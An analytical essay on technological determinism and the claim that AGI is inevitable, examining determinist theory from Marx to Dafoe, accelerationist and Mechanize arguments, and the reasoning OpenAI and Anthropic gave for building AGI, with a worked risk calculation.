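# Technological determinism and the claim that AGI is inevitable

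## What technological determinism is, and what "inevitable" can mean

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, or that it determines the shape of society, or both. Historians, economists and sociologists have argued about it since the nineteenth century, mostly over mills, railways, power stations and guns. The debate now includes artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many people who build, promote or fear AGI say it is coming whatever anyone decides. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by that.

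Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions differ, and a less demanding definition makes a prediction that AGI will arrive more likely to come true. Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Someone can consistently think that AGI is unavoidable and superintelligence is avoidable, so it helps to know which one a speaker means. Much of the criticism of determinism comes from science and technology studies (STS), the academic study of how science, technology and society shape one another.

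### Two theses under one name

In *Marx and the Machine*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1984) distinguished two beliefs that usually go together. A technological determinist obviously believes that technical change causes social change, and causes more of it than anything else does. MacKenzie called this the thesis that machines make history. But anyone who calls technology the "prime mover" of history must also believe that technical change has no social causes, which he called the autonomy of technical change.

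Neither thesis entails the other. A government might build motorways for purely political reasons and find a generation later that they had changed where people live. Technology would then have shaped society without following any course of its own. Conversely, telescopes might improve along a path determined by the laws of optics while changing very little outside observatories.

Claims about AI divide in the same way. One example in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* is a video lecture that US senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025, titled "AI could wipe out the working class". The lecture's title is a claim about effects, and it could be true even if AI companies were entirely free to build something else, or nothing. The claim that AGI is inevitable is about whether anyone could refrain from building it,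 so the AGI debate is mainly about the autonomy of technical change. The effects of AGI matter to that debate chiefly as motives, because rivals who expect AGI to bring them a large advantage have a reason to build it.

The word "determine" is also ambiguous. MacKenzie borrows a distinction from the critic Raymond Williams between settling an outcome, as a court does with a binding ruling, and setting limits, as the determination of a lease does. Plenty of evidence for determinism shows only that technology sets limits. For example, nobody could have built AGI in 1900 because nobody had the computers, but that doesn't show that anybody must build it in this century.

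### From Marx to Heilbroner

Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist. The remark is a poor guide to Marx's own views. MacKenzie points out that in *Capital*, where Marx discusses machinery at length, social relations shape the technology. The remark is also doubtful as history. The historian Marc Bloch's work suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because dues were easier to extract at central water-mills.

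The American economist Thorstein Veblen, who thought that working with machines changed people's habits of thought, usually gets credit for the term "technological determinism". In the 1920s the sociologist William Ogburn added the idea of cultural lag, in which institutions are slow to adapt to new inventions. Both men were mainly interested in how technology affects society. The French thinker Jacques Ellul came closer to treating technical change as autonomous. He wrote about *la technique*, roughly the spread of the most functional method into every part of life. Allan Dafoe studied determinism as an academic before becoming director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said that in Ellul's view people do choose, but under pressure that pushes them towards *la technique*.

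The economist Heilbroner (1967) gave the clearest statement of the determinist case in *Do Machines Make History?*. He asked separately why technology evolves in the order it does and how it shapes society. On the first question, he believed there was "one and only one grand avenue of advance", so a society cannot reach the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without passing through electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Most advances are small steps, so we find no experiments in electricity in 1500. And scientists can predict in general terms what technology will be able to do twenty-five or even fifty years ahead.

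Heilbroner explained this evidence by two constraints. People can build only what the knowledge of their time allows and what its workshops can make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder because metalworking was barely good enough, and Charles Babbage's calculating machine failed because it came too early. New machinery also needs other industries that can supply and adapt to it, which requires a slow accumulation of capital. Heilbroner claimed only that this argument was initially plausible, and admitted that people who argue from sequence can easily mistake what came first for the cause of what followed.

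His answer on society was more cautious. He argued that technology determines what kind of workforce and supervision production needs, but not the political regime. He wrote that the computer might bring the latter-day capitalist or the commissar, but would certainly bring the technician and the bureaucrat. He called this position "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James.

For AGI, the qualifications in Heilbroner's essay matter more than its thesis. He confined his fixed sequence to societies that are interested in originating and applying the technology. Hero of Alexandria built a working steam device in antiquity, but no steam-mill followed. A fixed sequence means that some stages must come before others, but it doesn't guarantee that the next stage will come. Read strictly, the essay supports something like "if people keep pursuing AI, its capabilities will arrive in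 roughly this order", which does not establish that AGI will arrive.

Heilbroner, the most quoted determinist in the field, thought politics could end the autonomy of technology. He wrote at the end of the paper that technology looks autonomous in a particular historical epoch, when market forces and science have released technical change but the means of controlling it are still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until societies had far more public control over technology than they had in 1967.

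### Bimber's three senses and Dafoe's typology

The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three meanings of "technological determinism." In the normative sense, people have let efficiency and productivity replace every political and ethical standard, so technology seems to run by itself. An example would be an AI company whose board judges each new model only by cost and test scores. In the nomological sense (from the Greek for law), the present state of technology and the laws of nature allow only one future, whatever people want. In the third sense, unintended consequences, inventions have effects that nobody foresaw, so nobody controls the outcome. For example, a company might sell coding assistants for ordinary commercial reasons and discover that it had automated much of AI research.

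Bimber then asked which of these senses counts as technological determinism. He argued that determinism should mean that the future follows from past states and laws regardless of human will, and that technological determinism should also give technology the leading role. The normative sense doesn't meet this definition because it rests on attitudes that people could change. The unintended-consequences sense doesn't either, because an unforeseen future need not be fixed. Only the nomological sense does. According to The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the 1994 volume, Bimber concluded that a theory of history meeting this standard would be implausible, and he urged scholars to drop the word "determinism" from the debate. The reviewer treats Heilbroner's essay as representative of the nomological sense, which seems too strong because the essay makes so much depend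 on whether a society is interested.

Bimber's test is demanding, but it is useful for assessing claims about AGI. Suppose someone calls AGI inevitable because companies want profit and governments fear one another. These motives may be an excellent reason to expect AGI, but the argument is not nomological determinism, because the prediction would fail if the motives changed.

Other writers grade determinism by strength. Hard determinists think technology drives events and people have little control over them. Soft determinists give technology great weight but think social conditions affect which inventions a society adopts and what effects they have there. Paragas and Lin, in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, place technological and social determinism on a continuum, and few scholars today would defend either end of it. The blog post *technological inevitability* (2008)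 takes a typical middle position. It argues that technology is a real cause of social change as well as an effect of it, and that its development is full of contingency and path dependence (early and sometimes accidental steps constrain later ones).

At Cornell, where Dafoe began his doctorate, the department told him that technological determinism was a straw man that nobody serious believed. But in a typology he published in 2015, he used the term for a family of claims that put extra emphasis on technology's autonomy or on its power to shape society. Under this definition a claim can be more or less determinist, whereas under Bimber's test it either is determinist or isn't.

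Dafoe described several ideas grouped under technological determinism for 80,000 Hours. The easiest to accept is technological politics, in which people pursue political aims through design. The straight boulevards of Paris, for instance, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Technological momentum is the tendency of large systems to become harder to redirect as people invest more in them, as with American cities built around the car. Like Bimber, Dafoe also includes unintended consequences. Ellul, Lewis Mumford and Langdon Winner made stronger claims, writing of technology almost as an agent. Dafoe's list also includes long-run patterns that no individual's decision seems to explain, such as Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the density of transistors on a chip. He attributes such patterns to military and economic competition.

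Dafoe also noticed that scholars' conclusions vary with how closely they study events. Those who study individual inventors and meetings find choice everywhere, while those who study centuries find trends that look immune to choice. He compares the second group to someone who noticed that the tides follow the Moon before anyone could explain why. Scientists who studied wind and ripples would have been wrong to dismiss that pattern merely because its mechanism was unknown. The comparison is fair up to a point, but forecasts of computing power can affect what they predict, as tide forecasts cannot, because engineers and investors plan around them. A smooth trend in computing power therefore cannot show by itself that nobody could have changed it.

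The Frailest Thing draws a distinction that applies to all these types, between determinism as a fact about history and determinism as something people believe. Many nineteenth-century Americans took it on faith that railways and telegraphs would bring progress, and they acted on that belief whether or not it was true.

### Four claims about AGI, and a fifth of another kind

"AGI is inevitable" can stand for several claims of very different strength. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

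| Claim | Applied to AGI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Nothing in nature rules out a machine that does nearly all intellectual work as well as people | Good evidence of a permanent barrier |
| Dated forecast | Somebody will probably build AGI by 2040 | 2040 passes without AGI |
| Conditional inevitability | Somebody will build AGI unless major actors deliberately and jointly prevent it | Research goes on freely for a very long time and AGI never comes |
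| Strong inevitability | Somebody will build AGI whatever anyone decides; choices can at most change the date | Major actors decide to prevent AGI, and prevention lasts |

Confidently predicting an event is different from claiming that it is inevitable. An analyst can be 95% sure that a parliament will pass its budget and still think the members could reject it. Forecasts of AGI also depend on guesses about human decisions, and a forecaster who gives AGI a 90% chance may expect that nobody will try hard to prevent it.

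The two inevitability claims can look alike to a single company or researcher, since both imply that abstaining alone changes little. They differ on what governments and leading developers could do together. People who accept the conditional claim can disagree completely about whether joint prevention is realistic. One who puts the odds of it at 1% will sound much like a believer in the strong claim, but that person's pessimism is about diplomacy, enforcement and politics, and a treaty or a frightening accident could change it. A defender of the strong claim has to explain why even a determined joint effort would fail.

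Even careful speakers easily slip from one of these claims to another. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that there is "a seeming inevitability to the time window when certain breakthroughs will happen". His example was the training of neural networks, where the key ideas depended on cheap computing. He said the breakthrough "can't" come earlier, because the computing power isn't there, and is "unlikely" to come much later, because by then any PhD student can afford to try. The start of the window therefore depends on what is possible, while its end is a forecast. That forecast is also conditional, because it assumes that chips keep getting cheaper and that students remain free to experiment with them. Dafoe used "inevitability" to cover all of this and hedged it with "seeming". Without that hedge, a listener would hear the strong claim.

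Unlike the other claims, the fifth is a moral one, that nobody *ought* to stop AGI. The STS scholar Dotson (2015) writes of the belief that certain technologies are "obligatory or unavoidable", and extends the criticism of determinism to "permissionless innovation", the doctrine that innovators should be free to try things without asking first. Obligatory and unavoidable are different things. Someone can believe that AGI is unavoidable and dread it, or believe that humanity could easily refrain from building it but that refraining would be a terrible waste. If preventing AGI were impossible, telling people to prevent it would be pointless, but it would not follow that building it was good, or that any particular person was right to help.

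In practice, people mix the two. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, voiced the excuse that critics of determinism object to: we have no choice, competitors force us, it's going to happen anyway. This treats an outcome that depends on what competitors do as certain, and comes close to absolving the people who use the excuse. Dafoe replies to these critics that reformers need an accurate picture of what they can change, or they will waste effort where the system pushes back with equal force. He has a point, but people who wrongly believe they can't change something also waste their chances to change it.

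### Why "delayed by fifty years" and "never" must be kept apart

The strong claim allows that choices can change when AGI arrives, so no finite delay contradicts it, whether fifty years or a thousand. This makes the claim harder to refute than it sounds, but also less useful to anyone deciding what to do now.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year carries the same 0.1% chance that somebody builds AGI. The chance that nobody has done so after *n* years is 0.999 to the power *n*, which is about 95% after fifty years and 37% after a thousand, and keeps shrinking towards zero. AGI would then be certain in the long run but improbable within the lifetime of anyone now making policy. For "never" to remain likely, the yearly chance has to keep falling. If it began at 1% and halved every decade, the chance that AGI never arrives would settle at about 82%. Delaying AGI therefore requires people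 to refrain from building it for a period, while renouncing it permanently requires the risk that someone breaks the commitment to keep falling for as long as anyone could build it.

Both sides of the debate can cite Japan's restriction of firearms. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the Tokugawa rulers brought the gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. The arrangement lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon, and after about fifteen years of upheaval Japan began modernising as fast as it could. Dafoe concludes that Japan could maintain its choice only as long as the West left it alone. Wiblin added that the sea had made the choice possible, since a country on the Asian steppe could hardly have risked it.

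The restriction lasted about eight generations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that choices make no difference, even though a believer in the strong claim can say that the guns came back. The case also differs from AGI because Japan went without something that its neighbours kept, while the AGI question is whether anyone, anywhere, builds it first. If every major power held back together, there would be no equivalent of Perry to end the restraint unless one of them broke ranks or an outsider caught up.

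The distinction determines which arguments are relevant to which position. "You can't stop it forever" doesn't rebut someone who wants ten more years for safety research, because that person can fully accept the strong claim and still campaign for the delay. Supporters of permanent renunciation have a harder case to make. They have to justify giving up whatever good AGI might do, forever, and a record of long delays won't show that the world can give up a technology permanently.

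## The case that AGI will be built whatever anyone decides

People who hold the strong inevitability claim can accept that choices affect when AGI is built. They still need to explain why no decision, however widely shared, could stop somebody from eventually building it. Most of those who have tried are engineers, founders and writers connected to Silicon Valley, and much of their argument comes from an older way of talking about computers.

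### The Californian background

The best-known description of that older talk is *The Californian Ideology*, a 1995 polemic by Barbrook and Cameron, two researchers at the University of Westminster. They wanted to explain how former hippies and free-market entrepreneurs, who disagreed about almost everything, had come to share an industry and an outlook, and their answer was "a nearly universal belief in technological determinism". The heirs of the counterculture expected computer networks to create an "electronic agora" where anyone could speak without fear of censorship, while the free-marketeers expected an electronic marketplace in which state power would wither. Neither side had to beat the other politically, because each expected the technology to bring about the future it wanted. On this view, governments that interfered would only hurt themselves, like people who defy "the primary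 laws of nature".

Barbrook and Cameron answered with examples of government support for computing. A British government grant of £17,470 made Babbage's Difference Engine possible, IBM built its first programmable digital computer because the US Defense Department asked for one, and federal money supported the Internet for its first twenty years. In France, the state telephone company launched an online network, Minitel, in 1981 and won users by giving away terminals. These examples show that public decisions did a lot to shape computing. They are weaker evidence against the idea that computing would have come anyway, which Barbrook and Cameron didn't really dispute. They wrote that every major industrial economy would eventually have to wire up its population, "if only for competitive reasons". They were arguing about who would control the network and who would get to use it.

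One of their targets was Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, who they said had merged the invisible hand of the market with Darwinian evolution. Kelly later developed the idea into a theory about the whole system of technology, which he calls the "technium". He wrote that when the supporting technologies are in place, the next step will emerge "as if on cue", and that if one inventor doesn't produce it, another will. He doesn't claim that details such as the exact circuit of a microphone are inevitable. He also leaves room for choice. A 2010 blog post, *Simultaneous invention is inevitable; Technology is inevitable*, quotes a passage in which he says the technium has a direction at the large scale, yet "at the micro scale, volition rules". In *Progression of the Inevitable*, he concedes that a convincing demonstration of inevitability would require re-running history more than once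 and getting the same result.

On his website, The Technium, Kelly separates two senses of "inevitable". In the trivial sense, an invention only has to exist once, and sooner or later "some mad tinkerer" will build a jetpack or a glow-in-the-dark cat. In the substantial sense, the technology has to come into common use. For AGI, though, the first sense may matter more, since the owners of a single working system could copy it many times, and a single uncontrolled one could do great harm. But this is also where Kelly's reasoning is weakest, because tinkerers can't afford a data centre full of specialised chips at today's prices.

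"Technology happens because it is possible," Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the *New York Times* in 2019. The journalist Garrison Lovely writes in his newsletter Obsolete that Altman was deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, and replies that technology comes from deliberate human choices. Taken literally, Altman's sentence is false, because many feasible machines are never built when nobody will pay for them. A serious version of the argument has to add a motive that people can't resist.

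Effective accelerationists look for that motive in physics. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the launch of the movement, known as e/acc, to a May 2022 tweet by a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos. According to Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising*, *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer with an AI hardware start-up. The e/acc manifesto calls "technocapital", roughly markets and technology working as a single self-improving system, an engine that "cannot be stopped".

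*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points on Verdon's Substack, gives the reasoning. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, in which matter rearranges itself to capture more energy from its surroundings and convert it to entropy. The accelerationists see life as one product of this tendency and intelligence as a later one. They count capitalism as a form of intelligence too, because it moves resources to whoever has a use for them. They argue that planners can't match capitalism because their models of society are too crude and planning suppresses the variety that lets a system adapt. In their view, higher intelligence is "naturally statistically favored" because it helps its owners find and exploit resources.

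This conclusion doesn't follow from the physics. In the forum thread *What's the deal with effective accelerationism (e/acc)*, a commenter with professional knowledge of thermodynamics pointed out that under the second law a closed system grows more disordered until it reaches equilibrium, and said he couldn't connect this to any social mission. Accelerationists also rely on England's work, but nobody can deduce what one species will do in one century from a statistical tendency of matter in general. Abundant energy doesn't guarantee that an economy will develop, since Venus gets more sunlight than the Earth and has not produced one.

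They also don't write as if the engine were unstoppable. They warn that over-regulation slows progress and that trying to keep civilisation in its current state is "a recipe for catastrophic failure". These warnings would make little sense if nobody could hold progress back. Without the physics, their argument is a claim about competition, that societies that adapt will outperform societies that stand still over long enough periods. That claim is respectable, and other people have argued for it more carefully.

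### Mechanize's argument, premise by premise

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the fullest recent statement of this case in *The future of AI is already written*, an October essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, which works on automating jobs. They argue against the hope that AI can remain a set of tools for human workers and never replace them. They write that humanity likes to see itself as the captain of a ship but is more like a stream running down into a valley, which will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. In their view, we will "to a first approximation" develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now".

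They write about full automation, meaning machines that can take over virtually every human job. That includes physical work, so it demands more than AGI does, and if they are right about full automation then AGI comes with it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, so they arrive in a largely fixed order.
2. Inventions appear soon after they become possible.
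3. Attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages.
4. Full automation offers advantages of that kind.

Conclusion: somebody will build AI that fully automates human work, and bans can only delay it.

Inventions have prerequisites. Nobody could design a telescope, for example, before people knew how to grind lenses. It is less clear whether prerequisites leave only one path. In *No True Scotland*, Maas collects cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technological paths, and suggests that the tech tree has more viable branches than we would naively assume, though he also asks how far such cases bear on the modern era. Extra branches would count against a fixed order of invention, but they might support the conclusion that AGI will be built, because if several lines of research lead there, closing one of them won't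 be enough to prevent it.

On the speed of invention, Barnett and colleagues cite simultaneous discoveries and the similarities between Aztec and Spanish civilisation. They also estimate, from the chip company Nvidia's revenue, that enough computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first became available around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That gap is short, but it comes from a period when well-funded companies were trying hard and no government was trying to stop them. Nvidia's revenue also depends on what its customers decided to buy, so human choices helped determine when GPT-4 became possible.

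The argument depends mostly on the premise about bans, because a world could successfully prevent AGI even if inventions depended on one another and followed quickly wherever people were free to pursue them. Barnett and colleagues offer four main cases. Many countries built and stockpiled nuclear weapons despite international efforts against proliferation. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but failed to hold back Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and within five years its controls had collapsed as the software spread online. Barnett and colleagues set aside nuclear power, because it has good substitutes, and human cloning, because its benefits would come too slowly.

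In all four cases, the restriction came after the technology already existed. Printers had presses before kings licensed them, and British manufacturers already owned the machines that Parliament wanted to keep in the country. The cases are therefore good evidence that a useful technology will spread once it exists, but much weaker evidence that people could not have chosen to leave it unmade, which is what the strong claim requires. Barnett and colleagues could reply that AGI is already half made, since its ingredients (chips, published methods, trained models) have spread widely, and that a ban would come about as late as Britain's did. That reply is fair for knowledge, but it works less well for the largest concentrations of chips, because they can't be smuggled out as drawings.

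The words "quick" and "overwhelming" also make the rule hard to test. Whenever a ban holds, a defender can say that the advantage must have been too small or too slow, and then no successful ban could count against the rule. To test it, somebody would have to rate a technology's advantages before knowing whether the ban held, and Barnett and colleagues offer no scale for doing that.

Their case for the advantages of full automation begins with cleaning a room. A worker with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They extend this to virtually every job and conclude that a nation that refuses AI will fall far behind the rest. This is a persuasive account of what happens in an open market, but a nation can only fall behind others that go ahead, so the argument has little bearing on a world in which they all hold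 back. The builder also gains only if the system does what the builder wants. A government that expected to lose control of AGI would not count it as an advantage, and the essay does not discuss that possibility.

Barnett and colleagues end by asking who wants to "help accelerate the inevitable", because Mechanize is hiring software engineers. The company sells automation, so it benefits if recruits, customers and regulators decide that resistance is pointless. That is a good reason to look for counterexamples the essay omits, but not to reject its argument, because its premises are claims about history and economics that anyone can check. The belief may also have come before the financial interest, since people who already expected full automation would be the most likely to found such a company.

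### Selection and completion

Barnett and colleagues appeal to competition without explaining in much detail how it overrides people's choices. Dafoe offered a mechanism in his 2015 typology, which he called "military-economic adaptationism". It assumes that people can choose freely, for any reason. One king might refuse muskets for religious reasons, while another buys them for parades. But their kingdoms compete in war and trade, and groups that adopt useful technology tend to grow richer and stronger. They conquer the others, outsell them, or frighten them into adopting it too. After a few centuries every surviving kingdom has muskets, and it looks as if the technology determined the outcome, even though every king was free to choose.

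Competition is a much better foundation for determinism than thermodynamics, but it selects only for technologies that bring wealth or power, and leaves people fairly free to decide about the rest. If AGI is anything like as useful as Barnett and colleagues expect, it is clearly one of the technologies competition selects for.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a version that doesn't depend on rivalry. His technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), states that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

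The condition concerns research in general, so it would still hold if every AI company closed, as long as physicists, chipmakers and biologists carried on working. Bostrom argues that general progress either opens an indirect route to a neglected capability or makes the direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort" will succeed. Applied to AGI, this may be the hardest argument for supporters of permanent renunciation to answer. If chips and methods keep improving, inspectors who only have to watch a handful of companies today might have to watch every university department in fifty years.

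Bostrom doesn't claim that a capability will be obtained by any particular date, or that it will be used once it is. He notes that his conjecture could be false if some capability is too difficult for any amount of effort, or if people never develop a technology that they could, even though research continues elsewhere. Permanently renouncing AGI would be an example of the second, so the conjecture assumes that renunciation will fail and doesn't prove it. Bostrom adds that one can give technology a large role in history without accepting any strong form of determinism. He thinks one could reasonably hold that if history ran again, there might be no Industrial Revolution.

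### A slowdown but no halt

In November 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith restated the strong view on his blog, Noahpinion. He was writing about the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster until they far surpass people. Others were debating whether one was near and whether to "pace the frontier", or deliberately slow AI progress. Smith thought the second question hardly mattered. If an explosion is possible, he wrote, it will happen, and only a complete halt would prevent it. Halving the rate of progress would just delay it, say from 2032 to 2037 or from 2028 to 2030.

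Smith quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge to argue that a halt is impossible. Vinge argued in 1993 that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He wrote that advances in automation bring such an advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Smith is slightly more hopeful. He thinks sufficiently frightened people could slow progress, but he doesn't believe "for one minute" in a complete halt.

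Vinge's argument has a gap. If every government is afraid and passes the law, then "someone else" has to be a government that cheats or a group that hides from all of them. Either could happen, but the argument holds only if one of them must. Smith's concession weakens the argument further. Rivals who agree to go at half speed need a way to check on one another, and much of what they would build to do that would also help them check a halt. A halt is harder to keep up than a slowdown because it gives up more of the benefits, has no obvious end, and lets a lone cheat gain the most. These are good reasons to expect halts to be rarer and shorter than slowdowns, but they don't make a halt impossible.

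### From the long run to the present

Dafoe's mechanism could have operated just as he describes for the past thousand years and still leave governments with a real choice this year. One reason is that selection can be slow. Suppose countries that adopt a technology grow by 3% a year, countries that refuse it grow by 2%, and the adopters start with a tenth of the world economy. The adopters would need about 450 years to reach nine-tenths. If they grew by 12% a year, they would need about 47. AGI might be closer to the fast case, or faster still. But how long a country can hold out depends on the size of the advantage, and Tokugawa Japan restricted guns for some two centuries before foreign warships ended the policy.

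Selection also needs differences to work on. The accelerationists themselves cite a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that a population's average fitness improves in proportion to the variance in fitness within it. While no country has AGI, countries don't differ in that respect, so none can gain a competitive advantage from having it. Whoever builds the first system must do so because they expect an advantage, and treaties, inspections or a bad scare can change what people expect. Military-economic adaptationism therefore gives strong support to the conditional claim that somebody will build AGI unless the major actors jointly prevent it. To reach the strong claim, its defenders must add that joint prevention will always break down eventually. They may be right, but that is a prediction about diplomacy and enforcement, and the history of lenses and looms doesn't help much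 in judging it.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, made a related objection to Mechanize's essay. He grants that humanity is not a very coordinated agent at present. But he thinks its capacity to act on purpose can grow, and that a civilisation with enough of it could deliberately choose its path through the tech tree. Barnett and colleagues treat that capacity as fixed. Some history supports Kulveit, since competition has often favoured groups that could keep their members from fighting one another, which is part of how states displaced feuding clans.

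Unfortunately, that process has no obvious way of producing coordination across the whole world, because states competed with other states, while the world as a whole has no competitor. People would have to build global restraint deliberately, before suffering the consequences of lacking it. Kulveit describes the situation as a race between those developing better means of coordination and those working to make human labour worthless, and he doesn't claim that the first group is ahead.

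## The argument that AGI is coming anyway, so careful developers should build it

The founders of Mechanize look forward to full automation. Other people who expected AGI feared it, and some of them started companies to build it. They reasoned that if somebody is going to build a dangerous machine regardless, it should be somebody careful. This argument has probably influenced the industry more than accelerationism has, since the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic relied on it.

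### Altman's email to Musk

On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk about developing AI. Altman was then running the start-up incubator Y Combinator. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit and is reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the top fifty or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would get start-up-style pay if the project succeeded. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

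Altman gave no reasons for his answer, but reasons wouldn't have settled the matter. If AGI is inevitable, somebody will build it first, but that isn't a reason to prefer a new nonprofit to Google. The founders had that preference because they distrusted Google, and they soon had similar doubts about one another. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one. Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, but they told Musk that the structure he was negotiating would let him become a dictator too.

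Altman's plans for regulation also fit his belief that nobody could stop AI. In May he promised to support regulation aggressively. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reprints a June message in which he advised Musk that a letter calling for regulation should wait until their own project was under way. Musk accepted the project's main terms, including a five-person leadership group with both men in it, according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*. Someone who held the conditional claim would more naturally have put the letter first, because on that view only joint action could prevent AGI.

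In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a more principled version of the argument. It argued that it had to be at the leading edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. This promise is consistent with the argument, since a second careful developer speeds up the race but adds little safety. However, OpenAI itself decides which rivals are careful enough to qualify.

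### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, gave a different reason for building. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues mainly that safety researchers need to work on large models. Anthropic argued that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers have to see how those methods change as models grow. It also expected that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

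Anthropic acknowledged that safety research of this kind could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and for a while it held back its own model for that reason. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, then began to deploy Claude once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. The decision to deploy applied the same reasoning to a single product, because a release adds less to the race when the public already has something similar.

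The most compact statement of the argument is in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company tries to train into its models. Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", it would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. The document gives no argument that powerful AI is coming regardless. It also says that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. This is hard to reconcile with the strong inevitability claim, since it implies that the course of AI depends on how well people coordinate. Anthropic's view looks more like the conditional claim combined with pessimism about coordination.

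### The argument in four premises

My formulation would be too generous to any one company if it used only that company's words, so here is the argument in general form:

1. Others will build AGI.
2. If we abstained, that would not stop them.
3. We would build it more safely than they would.
4. Our entry does not add more risk than it removes.

Conclusion: we should build AGI.

The strong inevitability claim would support premises 1 and 2, but a company deciding alone needs only the conditional claim. So someone could refute everything in Mechanize's essay without refuting this argument.

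However, the argument compares building AGI only with doing nothing. People who stay out can also campaign for governments to stop everyone from building it. Builders reply that they can campaign too, and that governments listen to leading AI companies. They may be right, but when a company builds AGI while saying it is too dangerous for its rivals to build, politicians have an obvious reason to doubt the warning.

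Founders are worse placed to judge premise 3 than the other premises. Suppose ten groups consider starting an AI company, and each estimates, with some error, how safe its company would be. The groups that overestimate their safety are the most likely to go ahead, even if the ten estimates are right on average. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

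Companies also change after they enter the field. OpenAI says that as a nonprofit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, and that it realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year. Donors rarely give that much, so a careful laboratory has to find investors and customers, who may want it to be less careful. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's 2023 essay, Matuschak objects that Anthropic did not discuss these incentives at all. He thinks the founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that Anthropic needed to explain why they would resist.

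The evidence on premise 4 is mostly a dispute about what would have happened otherwise. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, lists three choices that he thinks brought AGI decades closer: Google's publication of its research on the transformer (the design behind today's language models), the donations that launched OpenAI, and the release of ChatGPT. "Decades" is a guess, and Google had the researchers and money to make substantial progress on its own. But two of the three choices involved OpenAI, which Altman proposed because he thought AI was coming anyway. If those two choices brought AGI forward by even a few years, safety researchers have that much less time before it arrives.

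### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the last premise. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if others build AGI and 15% if we do, and we have a 30% chance of leading if we enter. The overall risk is then 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 20% = 18.5%, so our entry lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points. In general, entry lowers the risk by our chance of leading multiplied by the difference between the two risks.

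| Case | Risk if others lead | Risk if we lead | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| We stay out | 20% | – | 20% |
| We enter, with no side effects | 20% | 15% | 18.5% |
| We enter, and a faster race adds 2 points to every developer's risk | 22% | 17% | 20.5% |
| We enter, and rivals adopt our safety methods | 18% | 15% | 17.1% |

The case for entry fails if the added speed raises the risk by more than 1.5 percentage points, and nobody can measure these risks to within a few points. A founder who estimates the company's own risk at 15% when it is 18% overstates the benefit of entry by a factor of two and a half.

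The last row is the best hope for a company like Anthropic, because the benefit doesn't depend on the company leading. Anthropic (2026) offers some evidence for it, reporting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first safety policy. It is harder to establish whether those frameworks have lowered anyone's risk by two points, or at all.

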